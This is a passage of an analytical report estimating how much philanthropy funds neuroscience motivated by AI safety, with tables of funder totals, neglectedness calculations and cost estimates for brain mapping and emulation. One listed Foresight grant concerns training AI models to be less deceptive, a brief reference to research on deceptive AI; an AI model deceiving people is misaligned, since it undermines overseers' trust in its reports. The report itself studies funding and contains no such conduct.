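- Middle: count everything in the narrow total, plus a share of any brain research programme whose funder lists making AI safer, easier to steer or better aligned among several main aims. Use the funder's own division of the money if there is one, and otherwise divide it equally among the aims. Astera's neuroscience commitment adds $20 million a year, and its AGI commitment adds nothing because it mainly pays for building AI.

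- Broad: count the full amount of any programme of brain research or NeuroAI (research that joins neuroscience and AI, using either to advance the other) if the funder has named safe or aligned AI as an aim in any public statement about the programme or the division that runs it. Astera's two commitments add $160 million a year. Simplex also qualifies, as does other work that applies neuroscientists' methods to AI systems for the sake of safety.

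## How much safety-motivated neuroscience receives

Safety-motivated neuroscience gets roughly $1 million to $4 million a year, counting only grants whose main stated purpose is to reduce risks from AI (the narrow definition). Adding a share of programmes with several aims (the middle definition) brings the total to between $24 million and $29 million. The broad definition gives $107 million to $179 million, nearly all of it from the Astera Institute. These are rough estimates because most funders don't publish what they spend on brain research for this purpose.

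### Funders that give AI safety as a reason

The Amaranth Foundation is probably the biggest funder after Astera. James Fickel, who became rich by buying the cryptocurrency Ethereum early, founded it in 2021. Vance (2024), in *Eight years ago, this crypto billionaire went all in on Ethereum*, reported that Amaranth had put $30 million into Enigma, a Stanford University project to model the brain in detail. Fickel told Vance that the project appealed to him partly because a digital version of the brain could help train AI. He thinks nobody really knows which advances in AI are safe, so people should learn how to give AI human-like values, and keep it close to human abilities, until they can safely design something more powerful.

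Enigma's researchers record what an animal sees, how its neurons respond and what it does, then train AI models with about a billion parameters on the recordings. According to Stanford's *The Enigma Project*, they want the result to be a general-purpose tool for understanding how the brain works. Such a tool might be as useful for studying epilepsy as for working on AI safety.

The definitions depend on the funder's reason for giving, and Fickel gave safety as only part of his reason, so the grant adds nothing to the narrow total. Half of it counts under the middle definition, if safer AI and a better understanding of the brain are treated as its two aims, and all of it counts under the broad one. Amaranth hasn't published how long the grant lasts. If it runs for three to five years, it comes to $6 million to $10 million a year. Treating safety as Fickel's main reason would add that amount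 to the narrow total, making it several times larger.

Amaranth also has close ties to the people it funds. Andreas Tolias, who leads Enigma, co-wrote Amaranth's roadmap (Mineault and colleagues). So did Adam Marblestone, who sits on Amaranth's advisory board and runs Convergent Research, the nonprofit that launched E11 Bio, another Amaranth grantee. Such overlap is unsurprising in a field this small, but it means that the roadmap's list of promising research and Amaranth's grants are not independent evidence of what is worth funding.

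The rest of Amaranth's giving is harder to classify. The foundation says on its website (*Funding ambitious research in longevity and neuroscience*) that it has donated and committed over $50 million in the past few years to research on NeuroAI, brain ageing, the genetics of centenarians, and neurotechnology. Vance's figure of more than $200 million also includes Fickel's investments in startups, which received 70 percent of the money in the first 18 months. If that ratio held, about $60 million of the $200 million would have gone to academic research, which is fairly close to the foundation's own figure.

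If the foundation's figure includes Enigma's $30 million, at least $20 million is left for everything else. Some of that went to E11 Bio, and some to Forest Neurotech, which makes ultrasound brain implants for studying mental illness and neurological disease. Amaranth doesn't say how much each received. None of this money counts under the narrow or middle definition, because Amaranth hasn't tied these grants to AI safety as Fickel did with Enigma. Some of it could count under the broad definition, up to $5 million a year if the foundation spent the $20 million over four years. The startup investments don't count under any of the definitions. They include one in Bexorg, which keeps pig brains partly working outside the body so that drug developers can test compounds on them.

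The Foresight Institute gives much smaller grants, but its safety motive is clearer. According to *Launching Foresight Institute's AI Grant*, one aim of the grants was to speed up whole brain emulation, so that software based on human brains might arrive before an unaligned AGI. Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* is broader, covering both brain-inspired ways of making AI safer and technologies that help people keep up with AI.

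Foresight awards $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year in total, but it doesn't publish how much goes to neuroscience. Typical grants range from $10,000 to over $300,000. Foresight Institute describes eight past projects in this area:

- seed money to measure how every neuron in the roundworm *C. elegans* turns inputs into outputs
- silicon nanoparticles that would reduce the scattering of light in living brain tissue, so that microscopes could see deeper
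- a faster X-ray method for mapping the wiring of human brains
- a simulation of a brain developing from a single cell
- behavioural models that try to copy an animal closely enough to pass a kind of Turing test
- a report on the prospects for emulating a human brain
- a study of whether brain-computer interfaces could help people to oversee AI
- an attempt to make AI models less deceptive by training them to represent themselves and others in similar ways

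The last of these is research on AI rather than brains, so it doesn't count under the narrow definition. If Foresight made the other seven grants in one year, they would total $0.7 million at $100,000 each or $2.1 million at $300,000 each. That range could be too low because Foresight may have made grants it doesn't describe, and too high because the seven probably span more than one year, so these errors should partly cancel out.

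Foresight may also be leaving the field. It has told applicants that it is shifting the programme's focus and will fund only a few exceptional neurotechnology projects in the third-quarter round. Its newer programme supports AI "nodes", local hubs with office space and computing power. The grants listing site fundsforNGOs puts that programme at about $3 million a year. According to the regularly updated *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from the grantmaking platform Manifund, the nodes programme was all that Foresight offered in AI by 1 November, and its latest call was for work on local computing, coordination and AI-first science. If that is right, the estimate of $0.7 million to $2.1 million describes the recent past better than 2027.

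The narrow total also includes Steven Byrnes's fellowship from Astera. Its value, $0.1 million to $0.3 million a year, is a guess based on the cost of employing one researcher.

### The big AI safety funders and the British government

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives far more to AI safety than any other philanthropic funder. It has also paid for brain research, though apparently for scientific reasons, judging by its explanations. Open Philanthropy's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology Synthetic Neurobiology Group* (2018) describes a gift of $3 million over two years to Ed Boyden's laboratory for expansion microscopy, which swells tissue so that existing microscopes can pick out finer detail. Open Philanthropy said it had made an earlier gift to the same lab because success would have a major impact on neuroscience and nobody else seemed likely to fund the project.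 AI safety wasn't among the main reasons it listed, even though one of its two scientific advisers on that gift was Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic.

Foresight Institute later funded Boyden as well. Its *Fund the science and technology of the future* names him and Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania as the recipients of the roundworm grant. Boyden has therefore received money for mapping brains from both a funder that wanted better neuroscience and one that wanted safer AI.

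Coefficient has a separate call for technical research on AI safety. According to Granted AI, another listing site, the call covers research on large language models and work whose lessons would transfer to them. One of its themes is new approaches to alignment, so a neuroscientist could conceivably qualify. The totals below exclude Coefficient because it gives no figure for safety-motivated neuroscience. This could be a serious omission. If 1 percent of the $409 million that Manifund attributes to Coefficient for 2025 went to such research, it would be $4.1 million, more than the whole narrow total.

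The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $34.3 million in grants in 2025 and described none of them as neuroscience. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts about $29 million of that under AI and $2.5 million under biosecurity. The rest went to causes including fertility, longevity and forecasting. The closest match by name is Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, for which SFF recommended $1.014 million. Of that, $994,000 was a matching pledge, which the group could collect only if other donors also gave. The group's name alone doesn't show that it does any brain research.

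SFF also recommended $175,000 for Foresight. Any of that money which went on to neuroscientists is already in Foresight's figure.

SFF's giving could be different in 2026 because it opened a round of $2 million to $4 million for human self-enhancement and empowerment, which might suit brain-computer interfaces. It had not published the results by 1 November.

In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which pools money from governments, companies and charities. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the project's first 60 grants and put total funding at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The funded projects span mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. AISI doesn't name neuroscience in its summary or give the size of each grant.

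If all £27 million went to those 60 projects, the average would be £450,000. Cognitive science can include research on how brains work, so perhaps one or two of the projects would count as brain research. Two average grants would total £900,000, or about $1.2 million, which is the high estimate. The low estimate is zero. The high estimate is generous because it treats the money as one year's spending, while AISI plans further rounds and may spread payments over several years.

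The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs the Alignment Project, also has its own programme on brain interfaces. None of that programme's money counts as safety-motivated, because its aims are medical and technical. Neurotech Futures' *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* (2026) lists examples of what the programme funds, including interfaces that combine living cells with electronics, gene therapies targeted by ultrasound, and a grant for Forest Neurotech to test its implant in patients. Forest has also received a grant from Amaranth, which might count as safety-motivated under the broad definition.

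Private investment in implants is much larger than any of these grants, but all three definitions exclude it. Neurotech Futures counted more than $700 million raised in 2026 by 25 companies that make implanted brain-computer interfaces.

### Yearly totals

Several of the largest sums are multi-year commitments, so the first table lists funders' published figures separately from the yearly figures derived from them. Yearly figures are in millions of dollars.

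| Funder and recipient | Published amount | Period | Yearly figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight, neurotechnology projects | No separate figure | Yearly | 0.7–2.1 |
| UK Alignment Project, any brain research | £27 million for all 60 projects | Unpublished | 0–1.2 |
| Astera, Byrnes's fellowship | No figure | Yearly | 0.1–0.3 |
| Amaranth, Enigma | $30 million | Unpublished; three to five years assumed | 6–10 |
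| Amaranth, other research | At least $20 million, by subtraction | "Past few years"; four assumed | 0–5 |
| Astera, neuroscience programme | Over $600 million | Ten years | 60 |
| Astera, AGI programme | Over $1 billion | Ten years | 40–100 |

The range for Astera's AGI programme allows for the possibility that its $1 billion includes the $600 million for neuroscience, which would leave $400 million for AGI, or $40 million a year.

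The second table shows what each definition counts, again in millions of dollars a year.

| Source of money | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | 0.7–2.1 | 0.7–2.1 | 0.7–2.1 |
| UK Alignment Project | 0–1.2 | 0–1.2 | 0–1.2 |
| Byrnes's fellowship | 0.1–0.3 | 0.1–0.3 | 0.1–0.3 |
| Amaranth, Enigma | 0 | 3–5 | 6–10 |
| Amaranth, other research | 0 | 0 | 0–5 |
| Astera, neuroscience | 0 | 20 | 60 |
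| Astera, AGI | 0 | 0 | 40–100 |
| **Total** | **0.8–3.6** | **23.8–28.6** | **106.8–178.6** |
| **Total without Astera's two large programmes** | **0.8–3.6** | **3.8–8.6** | **6.8–18.6** |

The broad total should be slightly higher, because it leaves out Simplex, Astera's AI safety group, whose budget is unpublished.

The ranges understate the uncertainty. The middle total looks precise only because $20 million of it is a fixed share of one pledge, and nobody outside Astera knows how much of the pledged money it has spent. Astera's funder, Jed McCaleb, has another foundation, the Navigation Fund, which once announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund found that this seemed not to have happened and that the figure was no longer on the foundation's website. Astera's neuroscience programme is probably a firmer commitment, since it has a leader and a research plan.

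Without Astera's two programmes, the middle total is less than $9 million a year. More than half of that comes from one grant by Fickel to one university, and would be lost if Fickel withdrew the grant.

### Share of AI safety philanthropy

Manifund's bulletin has the most complete recent list of AI safety funders. These are its figures as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
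|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | 10 |
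| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **566.2** | **1,852** |

Both totals include some double counting, because these organisations fund each other. For example, Coefficient gave BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. The effect is small. Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund are expected to give $68 million in 2026, and $29 million of SFF's 2026 grants comes from Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's main donors. Even if all of this money also appeared in another row, the overlap would be only $97 million, about 5 percent of the total.

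Coefficient's figure of $1 billion for 2026 is a bigger problem because it covers catastrophic risks of all kinds, including pandemics, and Coefficient hasn't said how much of it is for AI. By 1 November, its public database listed $240.6 million in 2026 grants from its main AI fund and $46.3 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Manifund also found three grants missing from the database, worth at least $240 million in total, although Coefficient will pay one of them over two years. Replacing the $1 billion with the sum of these amounts, about $527 million, would make the 2026 total about $1.38 billion.

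Some of the other 2026 figures are also less reliable than they appear. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate for a programme that includes work on AI's effects on young people and protection against biological and cyber attacks. The $200 million for Longview comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down.

Astera, Amaranth and Foresight provide nearly all the money for safety-motivated neuroscience but have no rows in Manifund's table, so their money also has to be added to the AI safety total to calculate neuroscience's share fairly. Under the middle definition, for instance, the low estimate for 2026 is $23.8 million out of $1,875.8 million, or 1.3 percent. The 2025 column excludes Astera's two large programmes, which it announced in December 2025 and February 2026.

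| Definition | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.1–0.6% | 0.04–0.2% |
| Middle | 0.7–1.5% | 1.3–1.5% |
| Broad | 1.2–3.2% | 5.5–8.8% |

With the lower 2026 total of $1.38 billion, the middle share would be 1.7 to 2.0 percent and the broad share 7 to 11 percent. The choice of definition therefore affects the share more than the uncertainty about Coefficient's budget does.

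The most reasonable estimate for 2026 is about 1 or 2 percent of AI safety giving, based on the middle definition, which best fits Astera's stated goals. The share under the narrow definition, which counts only grants made mainly for safety-motivated neuroscience, is falling. Manifund expects AI safety giving to more than triple between 2025 and 2026. There is no sign that these grants are growing nearly that fast, and Foresight's appear to be shrinking.

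### What grant databases can't show

Searching grant databases for words such as "brain" and "neural" could miss relevant grants, and "neural" would mostly turn up artificial neural networks. Many grants never reach a public database, or reach it late. Coefficient's $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution was still missing from Coefficient's own database more than three months after the announcement. The public database of the Long-Term Future Fund, which the Transformative AI Fund replaced, lacks about 123 of the 823 grants that the fund made. Manifund built a database called Trace for this kind of question, and by November it had more than 4,900 AI safety grants from over 800 funders, worth $3.5 billion. But for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Trace itemises only 9 percent of the money and estimates the rest as a lump sum.

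Several funders have not published a list of their latest grants. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in AI grants, but it hadn't named the recipients by 1 November. Lightcone Commons expected to grant about $45 million in its first round and hadn't published the results either. Longview has had a private fund for work on digital minds, which could well support research on consciousness, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

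Even a complete list of grants would be a poor measure of how much safety-motivated neuroscience receives. SFF labels nearly all of its grants "general support", which lets the recipient decide how to spend the money. If an AI safety group used a tenth of such a grant to hire a neuroscientist, the database entry would look the same. Money can also pass through several organisations before it reaches a lab, as may have happened with money from SFF that went to Foresight and then to a university, and each could list it as a separate grant.

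Databases rarely record why a funder paid, either. An entry reading "$30 million, Stanford University, brain modelling" would not show that the donor was worried about AI. Vance learned Fickel's reason by interviewing him, and other donors may have similar reasons that no reporter has asked about. The totals here are therefore more likely to omit safety-motivated grants than to wrongly include others, at least under the narrow definition. But the amount they could be missing is limited, because a large brain research programme needs laboratories and staff and would be hard to run for long without other neuroscientists noticing who was paying.

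## What neglectedness means and which field it is measured against

Safety-motivated neuroscience receives $24 million to $29 million under the middle definition, so it looks neglected beside the $20 billion a year that goes to all neuroscience. Whether this is the right comparison depends on what a donor is using neglectedness to judge.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Coefficient Giving devised a way to compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns the idea into numbers. (80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives careers advice.) Each factor is a ratio:

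- Importance: good done per percent of the problem solved
- Tractability: percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources
- Neglectedness: percent increase in resources per extra dollar

Multiply the three and the percentages cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar.

Suppose solving a problem completely would be worth 1,000 units of good, and a 1 percent increase in spending would solve 0.05 percent of it, which is worth half a unit. If the world spends $20 million a year on the problem, a 1 percent increase costs $200,000. If the world spends $2 billion, the same increase costs $20 million, so each extra dollar does a hundredth as much good.

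The product is true by definition. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that it holds whatever the relationship between spending and progress, so a donor can't use it alone to predict what future spending will achieve. The donor also has to assume how tractability changes as a field grows. The usual assumption is that importance and tractability stay constant, so every doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem and returns are logarithmic.

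### Why logarithmic returns make neglect matter

If returns are logarithmic, a field that has received x dollars has produced k ln(x) units of good, where k measures how much the field has to offer. The next dollar adds about k/x, the slope of that curve. Going from $20 million to $21 million adds 0.049k, while going from $200 million to $201 million adds 0.005k, about a tenth as much. If k is the same in two fields, a donor who knows only how much funding each has received should therefore prefer the one that has received less.

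Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* gives the theoretical case for this curve. The argument applies to a field with many separate problems, ranging from very cheap to very expensive to solve, where harder problems are not systematically more valuable and no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. For example, a field might have ten problems that cost $1 million each, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each. Researchers who start with the easiest will solve the first ten for $10 million, the next ten for $100 million and the last ten for $1 billion. Each group does about as much good as the one before but costs ten times as much.

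People don't always start with the easiest problem, so Cotton-Barratt tried other rules. Researchers who know everything would choose the problems with the best ratio of benefit to cost, which also gives roughly logarithmic returns. Returns fall a little more slowly if researchers work on every problem at once, as they might if they know nothing. In a simulation with 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the last, doubling total spending from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the marginal return by a factor of 1.4. The logarithmic rule predicts a factor of 2. With 200 problems, the factor in the simulation was 1.9.

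A similar curve applies to a single problem if nobody knows how hard it is. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) analysed this case. If the solution is as likely to cost between $1 million and $2 million as between $100 million and $200 million, every doubling of spending brings the same chance of success. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) found support for this prediction in data on subjects including drug approvals.

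Cotton-Barratt warns that the rule can break down near the beginning or end of a field, so it may be unreliable for safety-motivated neuroscience, which is near its beginning. At zero spending, the formula gives the first dollar infinite value, which can't be right.

The curve may also have a different shape. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* assumes that funding opportunities follow a power law, with a few excellent ones and many poor ones. If a donor funds the best first, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to x^−η, where x is the amount already spent. Returns are logarithmic when η is 1. Coefficient Giving has treated returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but it used an η of only 0.375 for the charity evaluator GiveWell. At that value, an extra dollar in a field ten times larger does 42 percent as much good, compared with 10 percent under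 logarithmic returns.

In the comments on that post, Cotton-Barratt still favoured something close to the logarithmic model for the difficulty of finding research breakthroughs. But he allowed that a power law might better describe opportunities to *fund* research, because there could be a lot of mediocre research to pay for, especially if a funder advertises. This is plausible for neuroscience, because many labs could add a paragraph about AI to an existing proposal.

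If returns don't diminish, the size of a field is irrelevant. William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder, cited in Pablo (2022), suggest that it may then be more intuitive to merge tractability and neglectedness into one factor, the share of the problem that an extra dollar solves. *Against neglectedness* goes further and argues that 80,000 Hours and the wider effective altruism movement give neglectedness much more weight than they have justified.

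Neglectedness is most useful to donors who know little about the specific project. A donor who has read a proposal to measure how neurons respond to adversarial examples, and who knows which other labs are measuring this, has better evidence than any field's total budget could provide. But few AI safety donors can judge neuroscience proposals, so many will rely on neglectedness.

### The comparison field

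80,000 Hours scores neglectedness on a logarithmic scale, adding two points for each tenfold drop in spending. Problems that receive $10 billion a year score 2, and problems that receive $10 million score 8. The table applies the same scale to spending in four fields that a donor might compare this research against.

| Comparison field | Yearly spending | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All public and charitable neuroscience | $20 billion | 1.4 |
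| AI safety philanthropy, 2026 | $1.4–1.9 billion | 3.4–3.7 |
| Safety-motivated neuroscience, middle definition | $24–29 million | 7.1–7.2 |
| Safety-motivated neuroscience, narrow definition | $1–4 million | 8.8–10 |

Moving from the first row to the third makes the same research look about 750 times more neglected. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to rank above broad ones, and that anyone with a motive can make a problem look more pressing by redefining it.

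Importance and neglectedness should be measured for the same field. Suppose a field that receives $100 million is split into ten equal parts. Each part receives $10 million and looks ten times as neglected, but solving it does only a tenth as much good, so an extra dollar is worth the same as before the split. The mistake is to combine the importance of the broad problem with the neglectedness of the narrow one. Someone who argues that AI could be catastrophic, and that only $26 million a year goes to brain research meant to prevent this, makes that mistake. The $26 million should be paired with the good that brain research could do for AI safety, which may be a small part of the good that all AI safety work could do.

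The right comparison field depends on what other work could achieve the same goal. All of neuroscience is almost certainly too broad, because it includes work such as drug trials that wouldn't help with AI safety. If brain research is one of many ways to reach the same goal, other AI safety work belongs in the comparison. For example, many AI researchers study the insides of AI models without using neuroscientists' methods, and their progress makes the roadmap's eighth proposal less necessary. The overlap between neuroscience and AI safety is the right field only for questions that nobody else is likely to answer, such as which circuits produce compassion, and only if other neuroscientists aren't already answering them.

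How neglected the research seems can also depend on whether we measure money or people. Brain research draws mainly on neurobiologists and biomedical engineers, so it mostly doesn't compete with other AI safety work for staff, even when both compete for the same donor's money.

### The argument from $20 billion

The 2022 estimate of $20 billion a year for neuroscience, including $4 billion for non-drug neurotechnology, came from an argument about differential neurotechnology development, which means deliberately building the most beneficial or risk-reducing tools for observing or altering the brain before the others. Despite this funding, almost no projects had this as their stated goal, so a new philanthropist could help bring the safer technologies forward.

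The $20 billion figure is the most secure, because the gap would still be enormous even if that figure were off by half. The $4 billion figure is less certain. It combines roughly $2 billion of non-commercial funding with investment in companies. The evidence for the investment portion includes a single quarter, the last of 2021, when companies working on non-drug technologies for the brain and spinal cord received about $850 million. At that rate, a year's investment would be $3.4 billion and the total would exceed $5 billion, so $4 billion was a cautious choice. The estimate came with the caveat that an error of half would not be surprising.

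The claim of "almost no projects" depended on whether Neuralink counted. The brain-implant company, the one prominent exception named in the argument, cited AI safety as its motive and had raised $363 million in six years, or about $60 million a year. That would have been 1.5 percent of the $4 billion, more than "almost none" suggests. All three definitions of safety-motivated neuroscience exclude Neuralink because its funding is for-profit investment.

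Philanthropists have also entered the field since then. Amaranth's grant to Enigma, Foresight's grants and Astera's neuroscience programme all have safer AI among their aims, although none of the three is quite differential neurotechnology development. The total is still only about 0.1 percent of $20 billion.

The weakest step is the inference that nobody is working towards this goal because nobody states it. Funders can bring safer technologies forward without intending to. NIH weighs risks and benefits for patients when it chooses projects, and the US Food and Drug Administration decides which medical devices may go on sale. Both are acknowledged in the 2022 argument as work that could loosely count. But the argument includes no estimate of how much of the $4 billion was already producing the technologies that a safety donor would want first. Without that number, the gap between $20 billion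 and almost nothing is weak evidence of what an additional dollar would achieve.

The argument was more persuasive where it listed things to fund, because a donor could evaluate each one without knowing what the world spends on neuroscience. The list included a patent pool for less than $100,000 and three focused research organisations that needed tens of millions of dollars over about five years.

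### A worked example

80,000 Hours uses the term "indirect effort" for work that helps solve a problem by accident. In its example, few funders pay for research on the causes of ageing, but biomedical researchers answer related questions all the time, and most of the progress on ageing is probably due to them.

The formula for the value of the marginal dollar can include indirect effort. Suppose, for illustration, that targeted spending s is $20 million a year and spending on all neuroscience N is $20 billion. Let a be the fraction of N that serves AI safety anyway, counted so that a dollar of aN does as much for safety as a dollar of s. The effective size of the field is then x = s + aN, and the marginal dollar is worth k/(s + aN). A donor who looked only at s would expect k/s. The true value is that estimate multiplied by s/(s + aN), which is 1/(1 + 1,000a) with these numbers.

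| a | aN | x | Marginal dollar compared with k/s | The same if η is 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $20 million | $40 million | 1/2 | 0.77 |
| 1% | $200 million | $220 million | 1/11 | 0.41 |
| 10% | $2 billion | $2.02 billion | 1/101 | 0.18 |

Neuroscience is so much larger than the targeted field that even a tiny value of a matters. If one dollar in a thousand of neuroscience spending serves safety by accident, the accidental work is already as large as the deliberate work. If a is 1 percent, x is $202 million when targeted spending is $2 million and $226 million when it is $26 million, a difference of 12 percent. The choice between the narrow and middle definitions changes the size of the targeted field more than tenfold, but at this value of a it would hardly affect the value of an extra dollar.

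The same formula shows how promising brain research would have to be to compete with other AI safety work. Two fields offer equal value at the margin when k/x is the same in both. If AI safety philanthropy totals $1.4 billion in 2026 and we count only s, brain research would need to have just 1.4 percent as much to offer (its k) as everything those philanthropists fund. That figure rises to 3 percent if a is 0.1 percent, 16 percent if a is 1 percent, and 144 percent if a is 10 percent. The last would be hard to believe. The $1.4 billion excludes AI companies' own safety spending, and including it would lower all four percentages.

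80,000 Hours usually leaves indirect effort out of neglectedness and lowers the tractability score instead. This also works, as long as the donor doesn't ignore indirect effort in both scores. With a at 1 percent, doubling s from $20 million to $40 million raises x from $220 million to $240 million, so the doubling solves about an eighth as much of the problem as it would if s were the whole field.

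### Estimating a

Nobody seems to have measured *a*. It is the share of neuroscience on relevant subjects, multiplied by how much a dollar of that research does for safety compared with a dollar spent specifically on safety.

The figures for the first are rough. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, puts all neuroscience at about $30 billion a year, most of it clinical or concerned with disease. The rest is research on how the brain computes, including work on neural circuits and wiring maps. The memo is inconsistent about how much that research receives. One passage gives $0.5 billion for all basic neuroscience, another gives $1 billion to $2 billion for the computational part, and a third gives $2 billion to $4 billion. The lowest figure is hard to accept because the BRAIN Initiative alone received $429 million in fiscal year 2026. Excluding it leaves a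 range of $1 billion to $4 billion, or 5 to 20 percent of $20 billion.

The second part is mostly guesswork. If a dollar of computational neuroscience does a tenth as much for AI safety as a targeted dollar, a is between 0.5 and 2 percent, and the marginal dollar is worth between 1/21 and 1/6 of the value estimated from s alone. If it does a hundredth as much, a is between 0.05 and 0.2 percent, and the marginal dollar is worth between a third and two-thirds of that estimate. So a donor who thinks ordinary neuroscience is nearly useless for AI safety can still call the field neglected, but has to explain why targeted neuroscience, which often uses the same animals and microscopes, would be a hundred times more useful per dollar.

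Reviewers could get a better estimate by reading a random sample of neuroscience grants, scoring each one against the eight proposals in Mineault and colleagues' roadmap, and weighting the scores by grant size. The sample would have to be large. If 1 percent of grants were relevant, a sample of 200 would contain two on average, with a 13 percent chance of containing none. The scoring would also need to be strict, because the roadmap covers everything from recordings of single neurons to purely behavioural studies, and a lenient reviewer could fit a large part of neuroscience under one of its headings.

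Mineault and colleagues list past work in which neuroscience helped with safety, mainly methods for looking inside AI models and defences against adversarial examples. The whole brain emulation memo sorts major advances in deep learning by how much they owed to neuroscience, and finds few recent contributions. Its central estimate is that neuroscience will contribute about 3 percent of future AI progress, and it considers zero the most likely value. This estimate covers AI progress in general. If it carries over to safety, it is a reason to think k is low, which would make targeted grants less valuable too, but it wouldn't show that the field is more crowded.

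A single value of a also hides big differences between projects. Ordinary funders have paid for very little work on how real neurons respond to adversarial examples, so a donor can nearly ignore aN for that project. They have paid for substantial work on wiring maps, so aN matters there. The Allen Institute leads one of the centres in an NIH BRAIN Initiative effort to scale up methods for mapping a whole mouse brain. The British research charity Wellcome made an award for similar work in 2024 (*Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*), and the applicants ask in their summary whether learning from brains could help people make better AI. According to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*, a US intelligence research agency paid for part of a detailed map of mouse visual cortex through the Machine Intelligence from Cortical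 Networks programme.

### Projects with a minimum useful size

Diminishing returns poorly describe some of the projects that most interest AI safety donors. Raising the world's spending on COVID vaccines from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could have paid for developing a vaccine and delivering it to billions of people. Mapping a whole mouse brain is somewhat similar. Many neurons send fibres from one end of the brain to the other, and a map of one region shows those fibres leaving but not where they go. Until funding covers a complete map, an extra dollar may be worth more than the one before it.

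80,000 Hours thinks that rising returns may occur at very small scales, and that they are more common within organisations than across whole problem areas. Wiring maps fit this pattern, because neuroscience as a whole can have diminishing returns while one project within it needs $100 million before it produces the promised results.

Published costs vary widely with the method. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports Wellcome's 2023 figures for mapping a mouse brain with electron microscopes. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and having people correct the software's errors in tracing neurons would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The whole project could take 17 years. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates the correction work at about 100,000 person-years, which matches those costs at $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year.

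Max Schons now thinks a map of the mouse brain's wiring is possible in about five years for $100 million. He gives three reasons: expansion microscopy now enlarges brain tissue twentyfold, enough to trace its wiring with light microscopes; E11 Bio can label neurons with its own protein "barcodes", which show up as different colours; and Google has released software that does much of the checking. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) predicts a similar saving. These estimates aren't independent, because Schons relies partly on E11 Bio's method and Andrew Payne works there. E11 Bio would also benefit if funders believed the forecast.

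Payne says that human correction accounts for more than 95 percent of the cost with electron microscopes, but his figures support this only at the top of their range. He puts imaging at $300 million, aligning the images and tracing neurons at $800 million, and correction at $7 billion to $21 billion, which makes correction 86 to 95 percent of the total. Removing all human correction would still leave $1.1 billion. Getting down to $100 million also requires much cheaper microscopes and software, both of which Payne expects.

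Emulating a brain would cost more than mapping it. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) recommends starting with animals that have fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies, partly to learn how much data a good model needs. Schons, quoted in the whole brain emulation memo, gave the figures for mouse and human emulations, and he says the mouse could easily cost ten times as much.

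| Project | Estimated cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Emulating a brain of under a million neurons | Low hundreds of millions of dollars | *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* |
| Mouse wiring map, electron microscopes | $7.2–21.3 billion | Wellcome's figures, reported by Schons |
| Mouse wiring map, newer optical methods | About $100 million | Schons |
| Each later mouse map, optical methods | $10 million to tens of millions | Payne |
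| First convincing mouse emulation | About $1 billion | Schons |
| First human emulation | Tens of billions of dollars | Schons |

A $100 million map of a mouse brain, made over five years, would use the whole $20 million a year in the worked example. With electron microscopes, the map would take at least 360 years on the same annual budget. Mapping a mouse brain for AI safety is therefore realistic only if the newer methods work or someone else pays most of the cost.

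These totals make the threshold look sharper than it is. The partial map of mouse visual cortex took more than 150 scientists over seven years and led to a package of ten papers, so even an incomplete map is useful. Wellcome thinks researchers would need many smaller maps, combined with recordings of neural activity, to get the most from a complete one. E11 plans to increase the volume it maps about tenfold each year, which gives donors several chances to stop funding it. A small early grant can also be valuable if it pays for a test that persuades a larger funder to take over.

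Donors may find diminishing returns even in emulation. The memo guesses that $10 million spent before the arrival of AGI would bring human emulation forward by 0.15 months, $100 million by 0.3 months and $1 billion by 0.5 months. Each tenfold increase adds about the same amount, so returns are roughly logarithmic. One reason is that fewer than 500 people work specifically on brain emulation, and they couldn't hire and train enough others to spend $1 billion quickly. But the memo counts only the benefit of having human emulations sooner. It leaves out what AI researchers might learn from a finished mouse map along the way, and a minimum cost matters most for that benefit.

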